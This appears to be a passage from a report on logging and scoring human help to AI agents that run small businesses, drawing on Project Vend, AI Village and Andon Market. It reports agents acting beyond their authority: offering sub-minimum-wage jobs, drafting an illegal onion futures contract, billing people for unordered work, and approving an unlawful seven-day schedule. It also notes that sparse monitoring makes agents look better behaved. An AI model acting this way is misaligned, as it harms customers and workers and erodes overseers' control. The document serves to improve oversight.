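In Project Vend's second phase, some of the most important corrections came from Anthropic employees who happened to be in the same chat as the shop's agents. A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to supply onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash, the AI manager, drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which one side would pay the other the difference between that price and January's price. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan, according to Anthropic.

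The money at stake was small. Seymour had found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and if January's price had stayed in that range, neither side would have owed more than $60. The rescue mattered because the contract was illegal, but it would have had little effect on profit. An operator therefore needs to record which law or limit the agent was about to break, as well as any loss the helper prevented.

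On another occasion, an employee reported thefts from the fridge. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour. A colleague explained that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius dropped the idea, saying it would need the AI manager's approval anyway.

The project's overseers had to step in after a vote on what to call the AI manager. An employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed the name "Big Dawg". The employee then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested "Big Dawg". Claudius confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that Mihir was now chief executive. The overseers gave the job back to Seymour. Seymour had ordered that all financial decisions needed the chief executive's approval, so an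 outsider in the job could have gained a say over every price.

Whether these count as the operator's interventions depends on how widely the rules define the operator. The employee who knew about onion law worked for Anthropic but apparently wasn't running the shop. If only the project team counts, an agent can look independent while hundreds of colleagues correct it, but counting every employee makes almost any remark from a customer an intervention. Readers can apply either definition if the log names each speaker's employer and role.

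Employees also caused many of the problems that they or their colleagues then solved. A public shop might never get a request for onion futures, but it also wouldn't have a lawyer among its customers to help. An operator has to log both the tricks and the corrections, because logging only the corrections would exaggerate how much help the agent needs in ordinary trade, and leaving them out would make the agent look more robust than it was.

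Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a great deal of human support, some of it to get them out of trouble with customers. Its report describes a few cases but gives no total. In the acknowledgements, Anthropic thanks two people for "some sales advice" but doesn't say whether they advised the agents or the people who designed the shop.

### Restarts and automatic continuation prompts

In Bottleneck Labs' July run, the computer froze for three hours, an eighth of the agent's time. If the operator's equipment caused the fault, the fair remedy is to restart the computer and add three hours at the end. If the agent caused the freeze by opening hundreds of programs, the lost time is its own fault. In either case, software can restart the computer, for example after ten minutes without a response, so that nobody has to look at the agent's work and be tempted to comment on it.

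Leaving an agent offline also affects the result. John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, tried to buy something at Andon Market in June while Luna was offline. The employee on duty wasn't authorized to take any form of payment, The Next Web reports. The purchase then took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. The failed payment links and unanswered emails reflect on Luna, but the outage may not. Operators should log an agent's time offline, because it can't make sales while nobody can reach it.

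Counting automatic continuation prompts, such as those from Bottleneck Labs' "continue" loop, as interventions would make the real interventions hard to find in the log. At one prompt every ten minutes, the agent would have received 144 in a day. Instead of logging each prompt, the operator should publish the loop's wording, interval and stopping point with the rest of the scaffolding.

But such a loop still supplies persistence, which a manager needs. The evaluation company Vals AI acknowledged that the prompts in its October 2026 refund experiment may have made the agents more persistent. To find out whether an agent can keep going by itself, an operator has to run it without the loop as well. If the agent makes $200 with the prompts and stops on the first afternoon without them, the $200 is a result for the agent and loop together.

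The prompts can also do damage. An agent that has sent its adverts and sensibly decided to wait for replies may take "continue" as an instruction to do something else, such as change the price again or email the same customers twice. This may explain the repeated price changes late in Bottleneck Labs' July run, although the approaching deadline could explain them just as well. Letting the agent set its own alarm, within a maximum interval, would reduce the pressure to act needlessly.

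Agents can keep each other going in much the same way. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and Seymour had been writing to each other all night. In one message, Seymour celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of progress and an "infinite pipeline". Their conversation had drifted into "eternal transcendence". How long an agent stays active is therefore a poor measure of how much useful work it does without help.

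The prompts stop being neutral if a person triggers them or changes the words. Someone who sends "continue" only when the agent has overlooked an unpaid bill is drawing the agent's attention to a problem. "Continue looking for customers" contains business advice, even if software sends it every ten minutes. That sentence belongs in the published instructions if the operator writes it before the run, but it is a nudge if the operator adds it halfway through, and each repetition may strengthen the nudge.

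### What to put in the log

A useful log entry needs five things: the time, who started the exchange, what that person told the agent or did for it, how many minutes people spent, and what the agent did next. The published accounts are detailed enough to fill in parts of such a log:

| Time | Who started it | Message or act | Minutes | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, day 87, 18:49 | A spectator | Claimed that demand had moved to Japanese bears | Not published | Dropped its flower design and chose a bear |
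| AI Village, day 100, 18:22 | Administrators, after the agent's plea | Explained its misclicks and restarted the computer | Not published | Uploaded its shirt at about this time |
| Andon Market, summer 2026 | Andon Labs | Asked it to find the handbook and consider whether the employee was the right fit | Not published | Proposed a verbal warning |
| Andon Market, later | Andon Labs, after the agent invited correction | Reported earlier formal conversations | Not published | Recommended dismissal |
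| Project Vend, second phase | An Anthropic employee | Pointed out that the onion contract was illegal | Not published | Cancelled it |

The fourth column is the easiest to fill in during a run but nearly impossible to reconstruct afterwards. Helpers should start a timer when they begin reading about the problem, because diagnosing a fault can take an hour even if explaining it takes only a minute. If two people spend 15 minutes each, the entry should be 30 minutes.

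The software should save the exact words of each message. "Find the handbook" and "find the handbook and think about whether this person is the right fit" would both fit the summary "reminded the agent of its policy", but only the second hints at dismissing the person. The software should also save the account balance and the information the agent had at that moment, so that the operator can calculate scores and replay the decision later.

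The second column records whether the agent asked for the help. The log should also include requests the operator refused, because an agent that asks for advice 40 times and never gets any is less independent than one that doesn't ask.

A total number of interventions cannot replace these entries. Andon Labs could count the dismissal as one intervention, since it concerned one employee, or as at least two, since staff first sent Luna to the handbook and later told it about the earlier conversations. Both totals would be honest, but an operator who counts by subject will report fewer interventions than one who counts by message, and so look better.

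California ran into this difficulty with self-driving cars. Under rules dating from 2014, companies testing on public roads had to report each year how often they disengaged the self-driving system. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if the driver had to take over immediately for safety. The second condition required judgement, because a driver who took over early might have prevented a crash or merely been nervous. Each company decided which cases to report. Companies also tested on different roads, and one on quiet suburban streets could expect fewer disengagements than one in a busy city centre. By 2020, Waymo and Cruise, which both reported low rates, were saying publicly that the figures were a poor way to compare companies.

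A company could also improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. In a money-earning test, an operator who advertises a low count of interventions is similarly tempted to delay stepping in, most of all when the agent is about to do something harmful.

### Two scores

Two scores can make such a log easier to interpret. For a run that starts with *K*, let *W*(*t*) be the value of the business at time *t* after deducting what it owes. Let *t*₁ be the time of the first intervention and *T* the end of the run. If people spend *h* hours on help in total and the wage is *w*, the scores are

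profit up to the first intervention = *W*(*t*₁) − *K*

profit with help charged = *W*(*T*) − *K* − *wh*

The first score uses only results from before anyone intervened. The second counts help as a business cost, so *h* includes planned labour as well as interventions. The operator should leave out of *h* any hours whose wages are already in the accounts. Andon Labs similarly charges its vending agents a fee for physical help.

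Applying either score to the merchandise contest requires assumptions, because AI Digest doesn't report daily profits or hours of help. For the first score, if the chat counts as part of the rules while it was open, the rescue on day 100 is the only intervention, and the other three agents keep their full profit. If the shirt was Gemini's first product and went on sale after the rescue, Gemini's score is zero. If instead its sales were spread evenly over the 13 days its shop was open, about $12 of its $22 came before the rescue.

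For the second score, suppose that people spent two hours helping each agent, at $50 an hour:

| Agent | Reported profit | Up to the first intervention | With two hours charged | Help that would use up the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $126 | $26 | 2 hours 31 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $68 | −$32 | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| o3 | $39 | $39 | −$61 | 47 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $0 to $12 | −$78 | 26 minutes |

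Two hours of help would therefore take $100 of the winner's $126 and leave the other three with losses. Gemini's whole profit would pay for 13 minutes of work by each of the two administrators who rescued it.

The winner could also change. If Opus had needed 70 minutes more help than Sonnet, the two would have tied. At $20 an hour, two hours of help would leave Sonnet with a $28 profit and o3 with a $1 loss. Publishing the hours lets readers apply whatever wage they think is right.

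The first score depends even more on its assumptions. If the spectators' invented trends count as interventions, everyone's score stops on the second day of the contest, probably at or near zero. A single harmless message can therefore exclude weeks of evidence from the score. An operator who expects spectators should either close the chat before the run or state in the rules that spectators are part of the agent's market.

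Stopping the account at the first intervention also overstates the performance of an agent that someone rescues from a loss. Suppose an agent is $50 ahead and has signed an order that will lose $260. If a staff member cancels the order, the agent's first score is $50, but it would have finished at −$210 without the intervention. For a rescue, the operator should therefore subtract the loss the agent had already committed to.

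Neither score estimates what the agent would have earned alone. If the help was useful and the agent wouldn't have lost money afterwards without it, the unaided profit lies between the first score and the full profit. In the mug example, the agent had sold nothing when the owner mentioned competitors' prices, so its first score is zero. Its full profit was $640, and without her remark it would have made $240.

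If her remark took a minute, it would cost only 83 cents under the second score, at $50 an hour, although it raised the profit by $400. Charging by the minute works well for labour and repairs but badly for advice, which can be quick to give and worth a great deal. An operator who finds a short message in the log just before a large change in profit should replay that decision.

### How to score safety stops

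An operator has to stop an agent that is defrauding or endangering people, whatever this does to the experiment, so the scoring rules shouldn't give the operator a reason to hesitate. If each stop added to a published count of interventions, or if the operator's time came out of the profit, the operator could improve the result by letting a doubtful invoice through. Safety stops should be listed separately, and the time people spend on them shouldn't count towards *h*.

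The agent still has to bear the consequences of what it did. How a stop affects its score should depend on why people stepped in:

| Reason | What happens to the run | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent commits fraud or causes serious harm | It ends | Failure, with the balance after refunds and cancelled sales |
| The agent plans something illegal but drops it when told | It continues | A rescue, with a fine fixed in advance |
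| The operator stops something that turns out to be allowed | It continues, with the lost time added | No penalty for the agent |
| An outside event, such as a flood, makes the business unsafe | It ends | No result, but the run stays on the published list |

Bottleneck Labs' two halted runs in August, in which agents had billed people for work they hadn't ordered, belong in the first row. The onion contract belongs in the second. TechFeed reports that Luna once approved a schedule of seven working days in a row, which may have broken Californian labour law. Stopping this in time would also have belonged in the second row, provided Luna corrected the schedule when told. Once the employee had worked all seven days, it would have been too late for a rescue, and Andon Labs, as the legal employer, would have owed any extra pay. That money should come out of the agent's profit.

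Someone other than the operator needs to decide cases in the third row, because an operator who wants a good result could call any awkward stop a false alarm. She could ask two outsiders to read the agent's messages, without seeing its balance, and decide whether the stop was justified. The agent should stay paused until they decide, since an unnecessary pause loses a few hours that can be added to the end of the run.

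The number of stops also depends on how closely people watch. If an agent sends 20 improper emails, an operator who reads all its messages will probably find all 20, while one who reads a random quarter will find about five. An agent can therefore seem better behaved just because its operator read fewer of its messages. Operators who compare agents should read the same share of each one's messages and publish that share beside the list of stops.
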